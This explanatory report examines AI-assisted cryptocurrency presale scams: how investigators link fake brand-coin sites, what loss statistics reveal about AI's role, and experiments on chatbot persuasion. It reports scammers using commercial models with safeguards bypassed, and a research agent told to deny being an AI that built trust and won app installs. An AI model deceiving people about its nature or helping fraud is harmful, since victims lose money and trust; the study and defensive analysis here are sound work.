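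The evidence for a language model is much weaker. One reply the researchers quote as humanlike is "This looks good, I'll go with this one", which followed a photograph of a woman. A customer is more likely than a seller to write this, so the line may have come from the researchers' own chatbot, in which case it isn't evidence about the seller.

The study helps explain why the Google Coin chatbot is hard to identify. The conversations were short, with a median of three rounds of messages and a maximum of about five. A scripted bot might get through so few messages without running out of prepared answers. Even with full transcripts, the researchers could not tell a language model from a person.

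### Use that AI companies cannot see

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can report only the misuse they catch on their own services. Anyone can download certain language models and run them on their own computers, and no AI company then receives the conversations. In a case unrelated to fraud, Anthropic reported that a developer used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models. Anthropic banned the developer's account, which stopped the design work but did not affect the platform. A fraud group could similarly use a commercial model to build its website and a downloaded one to talk to visitors.

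Companies can also miss misuse on their own services, especially when a system prompt looks as innocent as the one in the dating apps. Nor do they publish a representative sample of what they catch. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so readers can't use these reports to estimate what share of scams use a chatbot. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for fraud, but this figure covers only ChatGPT and would miss a scammer who had moved to another model.

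Less criminal use of AI may be hidden from AI companies than criminals' advertising suggests. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined Xanthorox, a service advertised to criminals as an independent AI model, and found that it relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. The companies behind those models had at least a chance of noticing the misuse. When a model runs on a scammer's own machines, evidence has to come from victims, seized computers or people who know the business. Researchers have conducted interviews about romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a long personal relationship with a victim before steering them to a fake investment.

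## Similar presale sites that investigators have traced

A fraudulent website leaves evidence outside the records of AI companies. Its owner has to register a domain name, rent server space and show visitors where to send money, and outsiders can look up much of this. Malwarebytes did not publish the Google Coin site's domain, which made the site hard for others to trace this way, but two other security companies have traced large groups of similar sites. Silent Push's *New Finance Scam Discovered Abusing Niche X/Twitter Advertising Loophole* describes a network that was selling a fake Apple coin in May 2025, nine months before the Google Coin report. DomainTools traced the money behind fake giveaways and presales, and published its findings a week after Malwarebytes published its report.

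### How investigators link one site to another

An investigator usually starts with one suspicious site and searches a database of scanned websites for one of its unusual features. Each new site may have other unusual features to search for, so the list can grow quickly. The sites on it don't necessarily have the same operator, because some features come from a template that many people may use, while others come from the person who runs the site.

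Files are the easiest to match. Investigators calculate a hash for each one, a short string of characters that is the same for identical files and almost certainly different if even one letter changes. A shared file shows that two sites got some of their code from the same source, but that source may be a seller with many customers. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) describes kits for building fake login pages. These kits often include several ready-made imitations, so a buyer can put a new one online with little effort. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), romance-baiting groups buy their fake investment platforms cheaply on the black market or have their own staff develop them.

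Malwarebytes' *New turnkey kit makes it easy for anyone to become a scammer* (August 2026) describes a ready-made website, sold for $500, for selling imaginary "$TSLA" tokens. The site carries Tesla's name and logo and works in several languages. It starts with an "eligibility check" that asks for the visitor's username on the social network X, which makes the offer seem exclusive. Different buyers could independently publish nearly identical sites.

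Investigators can also match the small icon in a browser tab by its file hash. The icon usually comes with the template, so as evidence it has the same weakness. Copied logos are another problem, because an honest shop that sells Apple products may display exactly the same Apple icon as a scammer.

A name server tells browsers where to find a domain. If two sites share a name server run by a large hosting company, that means little, because these companies serve huge numbers of unrelated customers, but sharing a small one is better evidence that they are connected. Silent Push found that only 268 hosts used the name servers behind one of the fake Apple sites, and that many of those hosts looked suspicious. But scammers who have never met may choose the same provider because it ignores complaints.

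Analytics tags are stronger evidence of common control. Each tag sends a site's visitor counts to one account, so if two sites have the same tag, the same person can usually see the figures for both. But a shared tag can also result from careless copying. If someone copies another scammer's page and leaves the tag in, the new site's visitor counts go to that scammer's account.

A shared wallet address is usually the strongest link between sites, because scammers have good reason to show an address they control. Investigators still have to check that the address works, since DomainTools found invalid addresses used as visual filler in the code of several sites. Different addresses also don't prove that sites have different operators. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams that begin with a text message, describes a scammer who gave a new address for every payment request and said each was valid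 for 30 minutes.

Each link has its own weakness, so careful studies identify a site's type separately from its owner. *Tracing Cryptocurrency Scams* (2020) first grouped websites by content to find the types of scam, then applied the same method to registration details to look for common owners. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) links scam reports through shared infrastructure but calls each resulting group only a "potential" campaign.

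### The fake Apple "iToken"

On 1 May 2025, Silent Push found an advertisement on X for an "Apple iToken", which does not exist. The preview under the advertisement showed CNN as the link's destination, but the link opened a presale site with Apple's branding.

The trick exploits how X makes its previews. When someone posts a link, X sends a program to visit the page and collect a title and picture. The program identifies itself the same way each time, so a scammer's server can recognise it and redirect it to CNN while sending human visitors to the presale. A scammer can also use a link-shortening service, pointing the short link at CNN until X has made the preview and then changing the destination. Either way, the preview on X shows CNN as the source. Some visitors to the iToken site would therefore have arrived believing that CNN had reported the launch, and looking for such coverage is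 the check that the FTC recommends.

Silent Push's analysts created an account and began a purchase. They found a dashboard, pages for the buyer's tokens and recent activity, and instructions for first-time cryptocurrency buyers. In an invented quotation, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, announced that stage 3 was open at $4.50 and added, "next stop, $27.50". The site offered 22 ways to pay. Nine shared one Ethereum-style address and two shared a Tron address, so there were 13 addresses in all. None had received any money when the analysts first checked, but the site had only just launched.

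Two files from the first site also appeared on four other domains, all with the same hosting company. One was named "saved_resource", the name Chrome gives to part of a page when someone saves a copy, so at least some of the design probably came from another website. On 5 May, a second advertisement led to a nearly identical presale, whose style sheet (the file that controls a page's appearance) appeared on seven domains. A search for four icons, three imitating Apple's and one imitating X's, returned 82 results.

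Silent Push concluded that nearly 90 sites going back to 2024 appeared to belong to one group. That number includes more than presale pages. The published list has 79 domain names and nine bare server addresses, and some of the domains only redirected visitors. A few names, such as two built on "appleworld", could belong to unrelated businesses that use an Apple icon. But most of the others are obvious variations on "itoken", "isale" or "xsale", and several domains share the same files, icons and small name server. One operator therefore probably ran at least part of the network, although a seller who builds and hosts sites for several customers could leave much the same pattern.

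### The iToken and Google Coin sites compared

| Feature | Apple iToken site, May 2025 | Google Coin site, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | 3 | 5 of 5 |
| Presale price | $4.50 | $3.95 |
| Promised later price | $27.50 | $27.55 |
| Implied factor | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Dashboard | Transfers, tokens held, recent activity | Balances in Bitcoin, Ethereum and "Google" |
| Reward tiers | Six status levels, from Bronze to Legendary | Bonuses from 5% to 30% |
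| Payment screen | "Waiting for Payment" | "Waiting for payment" (screenshot caption) |
| Chatbot | None mentioned | "Gemini" |

Some of these similarities mean little, since genuine presales also have stages and any site that takes cryptocurrency needs a screen to show until the payment arrives. The promised prices are more striking because they are only five cents apart, when two people inventing a future price for an imaginary coin could choose almost any number.

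PCrisk's *Avoid getting scammed by presale events for the fake X token* describes a presale that used the branding of X and its owner, Elon Musk. The token cost $3.95, the same as a Google Coin, and the page claimed that buyers had already taken 64% of the supply. It named OpenAI, Tesla and other companies with ties to Musk as partners. OpenAI and SpaceX also appeared among the logos on the Google Coin site. Someone may have adapted that site from a Musk-themed version and left part of the old banner in place, or may have chosen the two companies simply because they are famous.

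Fake X tokens were circulating by early 2025. Pandagle (2025) reported in *Fraudulent X Token and Phishing Websites in Crypto Scam* that the researcher Dominic Alvieri had found verified accounts on X promoting them, including one with more than 20,000 followers. More than 20 of the domain names on Silent Push's list also combine an "x" with words such as "token", "coin" or "sale". The fake Apple, X and Google coins may therefore all come from one template, with scammers changing the brand and keeping or slightly altering the numbers.

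Even if the sites shared a template, different people could have run them. None of the six wallet addresses that Malwarebytes published for Google Coin matches any of the 13 from the iToken site, or any that DomainTools published. The lack of a match is only weak evidence that the operators were different, because Silent Push found that every site in the Apple network had its own wallets.

Silent Push went through the iToken site page by page, from registration to payment, and mentions no chatbot. A chat window would have been hard to miss, so the site very probably didn't have one. The scammers apparently found the format worth repeating on dozens of domains, and they bought advertising to bring in visitors. So the Google Coin scammers added a chatbot to an existing kind of site, and its value to them depends on how much more money the site made with it than it would have made without it.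 Comparing the takings of two sites built from the same template, one with a chatbot and one without, would measure this fairly directly, but nobody has published such figures.

### Money that moved in a circle

DomainTools examined how much money the scams took in, and its results show how misleading those figures can be. Its investigation began with fake giveaways in which Elon Musk or Donald Trump supposedly promised to double any cryptocurrency people sent. Only about 11 of the first 60 domains were live and showed a usable wallet address. The operator had added fake comments to the pages, and a program added imaginary transactions at fixed intervals. Three of the Bitcoin addresses began with "1musk", which anyone can get by generating new addresses until one starts that way.

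The roughly 1.5 Bitcoin in the two busiest wallets was probably the operator's own. The address that funded both had only six transactions in total, too few for an exchange paying out to many customers. The money left both wallets within hours and later reached the same address.

DomainTools treats another address as stronger evidence. It received 0.269 Bitcoin from the first wallet and later sent 0.00006 Bitcoin, a few dollars at most, to the second. The company calls this definitive proof that the two campaigns are connected, but it is weaker than that because anyone can send a tiny amount to a public address. In another example, involving XRP, the currency of the XRP Ledger, the sender and the scam wallet both traced back to one wallet at the exchange Binance. This fits an operator moving money between his own accounts, but also two unrelated customers.

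Counting deposits like these does not give the number of victims, and adding up payments to known wallets can miss most of the losses. In *The Poorest Man in Babylon*, Muzammil, Pitumpe and colleagues (2025) could analyse payments for only 6.7% of the investment scam sites they detected, so they present their total of $2.04 million as a lower bound.

DomainTools linked the giveaways to a second set of sites through a shared Ethereum address and similar registration details. These sites imitated real blockchain projects, including Monad and MegaETH. The fake MegaETH site asked visitors to connect a wallet and buy tokens. The purchase looked like a transaction with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can send tokens automatically in return for payment, but the receiving address belonged to an ordinary wallet with no such program. DomainTools suspects that Ethereum ignored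 the instruction to buy tokens but still transferred the money, so the victim saw a successful transaction.

The site's code appeared to contain a second method of theft, a button that supposedly withdrew free tokens but instead read the visitor's balance and sent nearly all of it to the scammer. If the balance was too small to be worth taking, the site prompted the visitor to deposit more first.

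The two apparent victims, who lost about $300 between them, almost certainly both paid through the scammer's presale form. The form sent 98.5% of whatever amount the buyer entered, and both payments match this exactly. The second was 0.0536825 Ether, which is 98.5% of 0.0545. An operator testing the form would have produced the same pattern, but the senders' histories looked like those of ordinary users, and one of them had funded the wallet from Coinbase.

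DomainTools believes the operation is much larger than those two payments suggest, because the operator had registered about 250 domains, arranged hosting in several countries and used at least 24 wallet addresses. DomainTools had checked only a few of the presale sites for payments. Some of the addresses the money passed through had also handled hundreds or thousands of transactions, going back to May 2024, before the current campaign's earliest known activity in January 2025.

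The best of these reasons are the number of domains and the small number of sites checked. The transaction counts are harder to interpret. One address received money in many of its 1,276 transactions but sent it to only one destination. DomainTools takes this as a sign of automated laundering, but a customer's deposit address at an exchange or swap service behaves the same way. The wallets at the end of the trail, with up to 916,875 transactions each, probably belong to services with many users, as DomainTools suspects, so their transaction counts and fraud warnings are weak evidence about this operator. It is reasonable to assume there were more than two victims, but the evidence doesn't support any particular number.

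DomainTools also suspects a Russian speaker, partly because of Russian-language traces in the code. If the operator bought or copied the template, those traces would have come from the template's author instead. Silent Push was more cautious, and had low confidence in the connection between the Apple network and the Russian domains it found nearby.

### Earlier fake brand coins

Scammers were selling fake coins in the names of famous companies several years before the sites in either investigation appeared. *Beware of a New Amazon Token Crypto Scam* (Vávra, 2021), written for the security company Avast in December 2021, describes one example. An Amazon job posting that July had started rumours that the company would issue a cryptocurrency, and the scammers bought advertisements that imitated news sites and announced the launch. The presale site had a countdown, bonuses for buying immediately,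 a dashboard for managing the imaginary tokens and an offer of free Amazon Prime membership. Buyers could pay in Bitcoin, Ethereum, Litecoin and other currencies.

Apart from the lack of a chatbot, this site was nearly the same as the Google Coin site, and it appeared more than four years earlier. Vávra wrote that the scams had brought in over $100,000, and that Avast had protected more than 300 of its users in a week. Tenable's *Elon Musk and YouTube Advertising Scams* reports a larger sum, over $430,000, for a fake SpaceX coin whose promoters bought advertisements on YouTube videos about cryptocurrency. These totals may include money that the operators sent to themselves, as the DomainTools case shows. Still, if even half the money came from victims, fake brand coins were already profitable without a language model to sell them.

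It is less certain whether a fake "Google Coin" existed before 2026. Malwarebytes gave no example or date for the earlier scams it mentioned. Kitco's *Amazon token scam shows vigilance required* (2022) describes promoting a new token with supposed ties to a company "like Google or Facebook" as one of the most popular ways to fool cryptocurrency investors. The article does not document an earlier Google Coin, but it makes one quite likely.

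### Scams that borrow the name of an AI company

Scammers have used AI companies' names much as they have used Amazon's or Apple's. PCrisk's *How to identify scams like "$DEEP Token Presale"* describes a fake presale under the name and logos of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The site was a wallet drainer, and PCrisk says some drainers estimate the value of everything in the wallet and take the most valuable assets first. Persuasive sales talk is less useful to a drainer than it was to the Google Coin site, because the visitor only has to approve one request rather than decide to make a large payment.

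Other scams promise profits from AI itself. Netcraft's *Recent Cryptocurrency Investment Scam Campaigns* counts 466 domains in one year for investment schemes with names such as "AI Arbitrix" and "AI Arbitrage". After May 2025, Netcraft also blocked 7,528 domains from a single campaign that had no AI theme. Netcraft selected these campaigns as examples, so they don't show what share of investment scams mention AI, but scammers were clearly still using the older themes heavily.

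Scammers also use the same names to get card details or subscription fees. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes emails that appeared to come from ChatGPT and told recipients to update the payment method for their subscription. The link led to a page that collected card numbers, names and addresses. On 5 May 2026 Microsoft detected 4,500 of these emails, 97% of them sent to targets in South Africa, and the wider campaign sent as many as 100,000 emails in one day. The scammers didn't need to hold a conversation with their targets, because people who already pay for ChatGPT expect to be asked for a card.

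*Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions* (Markovic, 2026) describes a network of more than 100 sites that Malwarebytes found. One used the name of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and prices across the network reached more than $2,000 a year. Visitors signed in through a genuine Google page, which made the sites more convincing but confirmed only that Google had handled the login. The operators built the sites from a $249 commercial kit, and on one site they left the word "boilerplate" in the name of a paid plan. Because anyone could buy the kit, the identical files were weak evidence of a common owner. Malwarebytes also found closely related developer email addresses behind the Google sign-ins, and it concluded from the files and addresses together that a single operator or a closely connected group probably ran the network.

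## What loss figures say about AI in cryptocurrency scams

Malwarebytes found one chatbot on one website, and the most similar scams, fake Apple presales, apparently did not use one. It concluded that AI-powered scam infrastructure "is becoming the norm, not the exception", relying on Chainalysis's estimate that roughly 60% of the money flowing into scam wallets went to scammers who used AI tools.

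Published figures for the share of cryptocurrency scam money with some connection to AI range from about 6% to Chainalysis's 60%. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in how organisations decide whether a scam involved AI.

### Where the 60% figure comes from

Chainalysis published the figure in a blog post on 28 May 2025, almost nine months before the Google Coin report, so it can cover only the first months of 2025. Jakobson, in *AI-Enabled Crypto Scams Explode 200% in a Year*, reported that the share had been a little over 20% in 2024. The share of the money had therefore nearly tripled, but the article's opening sentence described this as an increase of almost 200% in the number of successful scams that use AI. A few very large operations could raise the share that much without any change in the number of scams.

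Chainalysis defined AI use broadly. Its examples included deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people), voice cloning, phishing bots, impersonation and fake trading platforms. Some of those platforms promised profits from an AI algorithm that did not exist, so AI may have featured only in the sales pitch. The post also covered chatbot scams and fake customer support, but Jakobson gives no separate figure for either.

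The method also counts all the money a scammer takes, no matter what the AI was used for. If a group spends $200 on face-swapping software and collects $1 million, the whole $1 million counts toward the 60%, even if most victims never saw the altered face.

### AI-linked scams in the Senate testimony

In January 2026, Jacqueline Burns Koven, who heads Chainalysis's work on cyber threats, told the US Senate's Committee on Aging that cryptocurrency scams took an estimated $17 billion worldwide in 2025 (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). Chainalysis had traced at least $14 billion to scam wallets by then, and the rest is a forecast of what it will find as it identifies more of these wallets. Investment Executive's *Hey Grok, supercharge my crypto scam!* reports that the company's first total for 2024 was $9.9 billion and later rose to $12 billion, an increase of 21%. The same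 increase on $14 billion gives just under $17 billion. Some of this money may be the scammers' own, as some was in the wallets that DomainTools traced.

To study AI use in scams, Chainalysis looked for payments from scam wallets to Chinese sellers of face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models, many of whom trade on Telegram. In the table below, AI-linked scams are those that made such payments, and the comparison group is scams with no visible payments of this kind. The last row, which is not a Chainalysis figure, is the second row divided by the third.

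| Measure | AI-linked scams | Other scams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takings per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |
| Daily revenue divided by transfers | $138 | $133 | 1.04 |

Burns Koven does not give the number of scams in either group, so the averages could come from dozens of scams or thousands. The 60% figure does not show that most scams use AI. If AI-linked scams take an average of $3.2 million each and others take $719,000, the AI-linked ones need to make up only a quarter of all scams to collect 60% of the money. This is just an illustration, since the two estimates cover different periods and may use different methods.

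The comparison group also includes scammers who use AI. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, and Chainalysis cannot see those payments on a blockchain. A scammer who pays for a chatbot by card, or downloads a free model, therefore counts as having no link to AI. Many of the scammers OpenAI caught using ChatGPT could be in this group. The Google Coin site would also be in it, unless one of its wallets had paid a seller that Chainalysis knew about.

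AMBCrypto's *Crypto scam losses could reach $17B as approval phishing operations scale*, from June 2026, calls AI-enhanced scams 4.5 times more profitable than those "that did not use AI". The figure comes from Chainalysis, which measured revenue, not profit, and could not tell which of the other scams used AI.

### Why larger operations may simply buy more tools

A large fraud group has the money, staff and incentive to try whatever tools are on sale, while one person with a copied web page may buy none. If the large groups were already taking more money before they bought any AI tools, AI-linked scams would take more than other scams even if the tools were useless. This is a selection problem, because the scammers who buy AI tools differ from the others in ways that also affect their income.

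Other figures in the testimony suggest that the problem is serious. Scams that used ready-made phishing kits were 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Some scam kits cost as little as $20, according to Investment Executive, and a $20 kit is unlikely to multiply anyone's income by 688. More likely, well-organised groups routinely buy kits and accounts, and they may buy AI tools in the same way. If the ratios did measure the effects of the tools, AI, at 4.5, would be by far the least useful of the three.

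The timing of purchases could show whether scammers earn more after buying AI. Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) examined this on Huione Guarantee, an online marketplace affiliated with a Cambodian conglomerate, where scammers could buy stolen data, web hosting and AI software. One seller advertised face-changing services for $200, and Chainalysis identified likely customers by payments matching that price. One of them paid on 22 October and received money from a romance-baiting scam three days later.

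Chainalysis found a similar pattern across five major romance-baiting scams. When payments to AI sellers on Huione rose, the scams' takings rose 2 to 11 days later. Payments to the AI sellers then rose again after another 20 to 27 days. Chainalysis thinks the scammers were reinvesting their proceeds. If so, income leads to AI purchases, though AI purchases may also increase income.

The short delay also makes it unlikely that scammers used the software for most of the persuading. Romance-baiting takes a long time, and a tool bought three days before a payment would have come too late to help build the relationship. It might have helped with a last step, such as a video call in which the scammer had to look like the person in the photographs. But the same pattern would appear if a group stocked up on supplies before each round of fraud.

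AI sellers were also a small part of this trade. In 2024, scammers on Huione paid mostly for social media management, and AI sellers and data sellers had the fewest transfers with the other groups that Chainalysis examined.

A fairer test would start with groups of similar size and compare how much their takings changed after some of them bought AI tools. Burns Koven's testimony contains no such comparison. Like Malwarebytes, Chainalysis also has a commercial interest. It sells Alterya, a fraud detection product that uses AI, and the testimony recommends this kind of technology to Congress and names Alterya several times.

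### More payments or larger ones

Burns Koven concludes from the higher figures for AI-linked scams that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. If persuasion mattered a great deal, one might expect each payment to be larger. But daily revenue divided by daily transfers is about $138 for AI-linked scams and $133 for the others, which suggests that nearly all the difference in daily revenue comes from the number of payments.

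The division is only a rough guide because it mixes a median with an average. The median is the revenue of the middle scam, so a few very large scams barely affect it, but they can greatly raise the average number of transfers. Suppose three scams receive 2, 4 and 99 payments a day, and every payment is $500. Their median daily revenue is $2,000 and their average number of transfers is 35. Dividing the first by the second gives about $57 per payment, far below the actual $500.

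The real figures have the same weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that Chainalysis put the average scam payment in 2025 at $2,764, about 20 times the $138 and $133 that the division gives. A few very large operations probably raise the averages in the table too. At the median rate of $518 a day, a scam in the comparison group would need almost four years to collect that group's average of $719,000. The similarity of the two results is therefore weak evidence that the payments were of similar size, and neither result is a typical payment.

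Even a reliable count of payments would not show whether a scam reached more people or persuaded a larger share of them. If 1,000 people visit a site and 10 pay, the operator can get to 20 payments by doubling either the number of visitors or the share who pay. One victim may also pay several times. Measuring how persuasive a chatbot is requires knowing how many people talked to it and left without paying, which no blockchain records.

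Scammers can reach huge numbers of people without talking to them. Burns Koven reports that impersonation scams, the category closest to the Google Coin site, grew by 1,400% in 2025. Her main example is a text message campaign that imitated the US toll service E-ZPass. The senders used Lighthouse, a kit with hundreds of templates for fake websites. In 20 days, Lighthouse's customers created about 200,000 fraudulent sites and used them to target well over a million people in at least 121 countries.

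The testimony also reports that, since around 2022, romance-baiting scams have taken in noticeably less money during the seven-day public holiday for Chinese New Year. Burns Koven uses this to show that many of the scammers are in East and Southeast Asia. The drop also suggests that the scams' income still depended on people being at work, although money launderers and some of the victims may have been on holiday too. If language models were replacing these workers, the drop should get smaller from year to year. Chainalysis could run this fairly direct test with data it already has.

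### What victims report to the FTC and the FBI

Complaint data come from victims, so they include people who paid by bank transfer or card, whom Chainalysis cannot see. Malwarebytes quotes the FTC's figure of $5.7 billion in reported losses to investment scams in 2024, up 24% from 2023. Reported losses to all fraud exceeded $12.5 billion. The FTC received about as many reports as the year before, but the share of people who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. More convincing scams could explain this rise, and AI could be one reason for them, but none of these totals counts scams that used AI separately.

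The FTC presented newer figures to Congress on 25 March 2026 in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Reported losses in 2025 reached $7.9 billion for investment scams and $15.9 billion for all fraud, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The Daily Hodl (2026) quotes the FTC as saying that the rise since 2020 comes largely from more people losing $100,000 or more. Losses of that size fit a long romance-baiting scam better than a website that would accept a few dollars. The FTC also counts impostor scams separately, and recorded $3.5 billion in losses to them in 2025, so someone who paid for a Google Coin might appear in that category instead.

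The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers about a million complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, with total losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints are labeled "AI Related" and account for $893 million in losses. The label means only that the complaint mentions artificial intelligence, so it could apply to a victim of a platform that falsely promised AI trading, but not to someone who chatted for months with a language model and took it for a person.

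| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Share labelled as AI-related | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Any mention of cryptocurrency | 4.2–4.8% | 5.8–6.5% |

The last row has ranges because the FBI gives two counts of complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency. One is 7,623 complaints with losses of $659 million, and the other is 8,712 with losses of $742 million. Perhaps staff took the counts from the database at different times. On either count, the share of losses is about a tenth of Chainalysis's 60%.

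Romance fraud has a lower share than investment fraud, even though conversation is central to it. This may be because victims find some uses of AI easier to recognise than others. News coverage can reveal that a celebrity's video endorsement was fake, but a text conversation may leave no sign of who or what wrote it. The FBI's count therefore probably misses many cases where scammers used a language model to write their messages.

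The Google Coin chatbot told visitors that it was an AI assistant, so anyone who lost money after talking to it would have had good reason to mention AI or Gemini in a complaint. That complaint could then be labelled AI-related even if the chatbot was a scripted bot. The FBI's data should therefore cover chatbots that openly claim to be AI better than hidden ones. Losses in all investment complaints labelled AI-related in 2025, including those about celebrity deepfakes, totalled $632 million. If chatbots posing as famous AI assistants had already been taking billions from Americans, that total would probably have been higher. However, it covers only people who complained, and the year ended before Malwarebytes published its report.

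The FBI also compares the $632 million with more than $8 billion in total investment losses, and says this demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the comparison cannot demonstrate it, because the gap would be the same if most of these scams had used no AI.

The average loss in an investment complaint was about $145,000 when the complaint mentioned AI and $117,000 when it did not. This 24% difference is much smaller than Chainalysis's factor of 4.5, but the FBI figures measure one person's loss, while the Chainalysis figures measure what a whole operation took. Both are consistent with AI-linked scams having more victims who each lose similar amounts. A few enormous losses could explain the 24%, as could a tendency for people who lose more to write longer complaints. The FBI's comparisons with 2023 and 2024 contain no AI figures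 for those years, so there is no trend to examine yet.

Law enforcement agencies believe that only 2% to 6.7% of fraud victims report their losses, according to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* on Fraud.org. It also cites an FTC estimate, adjusted for underreporting, of $196 billion in losses for a single year. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), a campaign group, used FBI data to estimate losses of $148 billion for all scams and $6.3 billion for those involving AI. Both figures are about seven times what the FBI recorded, so the group seems to have used the same multiplier for each. That makes AI fraud look larger but adds no evidence about its share of total losses.

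The FTC and FBI totals also can't be added together. Malwarebytes, for example, advises victims to report to both agencies.

### Reports on Chainabuse

The steepest growth figure comes from TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis that runs Chainabuse, a website where anyone can report a cryptocurrency scam. TRM Labs' *AI-enabled Fraud* gives a 456% increase in reports of scams using generative AI between May 2024 and April 2025, compared with the previous 12 months. Reports had already risen 78% in those 12 months. Together, the two increases amount to a roughly tenfold rise in two years.

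TRM Labs does not give the number of reports behind these percentages, so the total could have gone from 10 to about 100 or from 1,000 to about 10,000. Chainabuse users decide what to report and whether AI was involved, so the number could have risen because the site became better known or more people had learned what a deepfake is.

Deepfakes are the type of AI scam that Chainabuse users report most often. In one case from June 2024, a user lost money to a fake Elon Musk giveaway on YouTube. The scammers' address appears to have received payments from several victims within about 20 minutes, probably while the video was streaming live. The same scammers received at least $5 million between March 2024 and January 2025. Viewers had only a video and a website, so an AI scam can evidently make millions without a chatbot. TRM Labs says scammers can build chatbots with language models, but does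 not count these chatbots.

### Whether any of the figures isolates chatbots

The sources agree that scam losses rose in 2025. Losses reported to the FTC and the FBI were 27% and 26% higher, respectively, than in 2024, and Chainalysis had already traced more money for 2025 than its revised total for 2024. Chainalysis and TRM Labs found payments from scam wallets to people who sell AI tools. This is good evidence that some scammers think the tools are worth buying, whatever the effect on their income.

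None of the sources measures how much money chatbots on websites bring in. Chainalysis groups language models with face-swapping software and, as AMBCrypto noted in June 2026, had not broken its results down by type of tool. The FTC's totals do not separate out scams that use AI. The FBI comes closest, writing that investment scammers use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. It gives no figure for this, and the description fits a person pasting ChatGPT's replies into WhatsApp as well as it fits a chat window on a presale site.

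The FBI could collect the missing information by asking people who file a complaint whether they used an automated assistant on the scam site before they paid.

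## Experiments on whether chatbots can win trust and money

Unlike loss figures, an experiment can isolate the effect of a chatbot. If researchers randomly assign people to large groups that either talk to a chatbot or don't, a clear difference in what the groups do afterwards probably comes from the chatbot. But researchers can't defraud people, so they measure something harmless, such as whether people install an app or give away part of a £1 bonus. This makes the results harder to apply to fraud.

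### A week of chat with a person and a language model

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* came closest to testing a real scam. The study began with interviews, held between 2022 and 2025, with 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 had worked at higher levels, for example as team leaders, money launderers or AI specialists. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and won their trust, then had to pass each victim to a senior colleague, who went after the money.

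From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders interviewed after that said they used ChatGPT daily, usually by copying and pasting. They used it to translate, polish their wording and draft replies to victims' messages. None described a language model that handled the whole trust-building stage alone. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paid access to a model. The researchers found many interviewees through charities and survivor networks, so the sample may not represent the whole industry.

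To test whether a language model could build trust, the researchers ran an experiment with 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, who believed the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a software agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o; newer models are now more capable. The agent added small typing errors, waited before answering and had instructions to deny being an AI. On the last day, both partners tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app.

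The volunteers scored the agent higher than the human partner on a combined measure of trust. If they had trusted both equally, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). They also sent the agent most of their messages, and 46% of them installed its app when asked, compared with 18% for the human partner.

With 22 volunteers, those percentages mean that about ten people installed the agent's app and four installed the human's. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people installed both. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the agent's, two equally persuasive partners would produce a gap this large by chance about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, that chance would be about 18%. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so some volunteers may just have preferred the productivity app.

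The human partners were also a weaker comparison than real scammers would have been, because they chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, without months of practice or a violent boss. The result is good evidence that a language model can win a stranger's trust over a week, but weaker evidence that it does so better than a professional scammer.

An ethics board approved the deception because the risks were low. The researchers monitored the chats for signs of distress, told the volunteers the truth at the end and let them delete their data. The researchers could not ask for money, and someone who installs a free app can delete it a minute later.

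### Real donations from a £1 bonus

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used real money and far more people. Three of their four experiments were about political opinions. In one, the AI models moved people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people each received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children.

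Before deciding, 1,528 of them had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Another 1,019 talked to one of 18 professional fundraisers, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The remaining 341 chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

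Compared with the unrelated chat, talking with Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and talking with a fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence. The fundraisers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain their smaller effect. More people donated after talking with Claude, and those who donated also gave more each.

This result is more relevant to a presale site than the week on WhatsApp is, because the conversations lasted only about ten minutes. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect on donations. That matters less to a scammer, who needs only one irreversible payment, than to a charity looking for regular donors.

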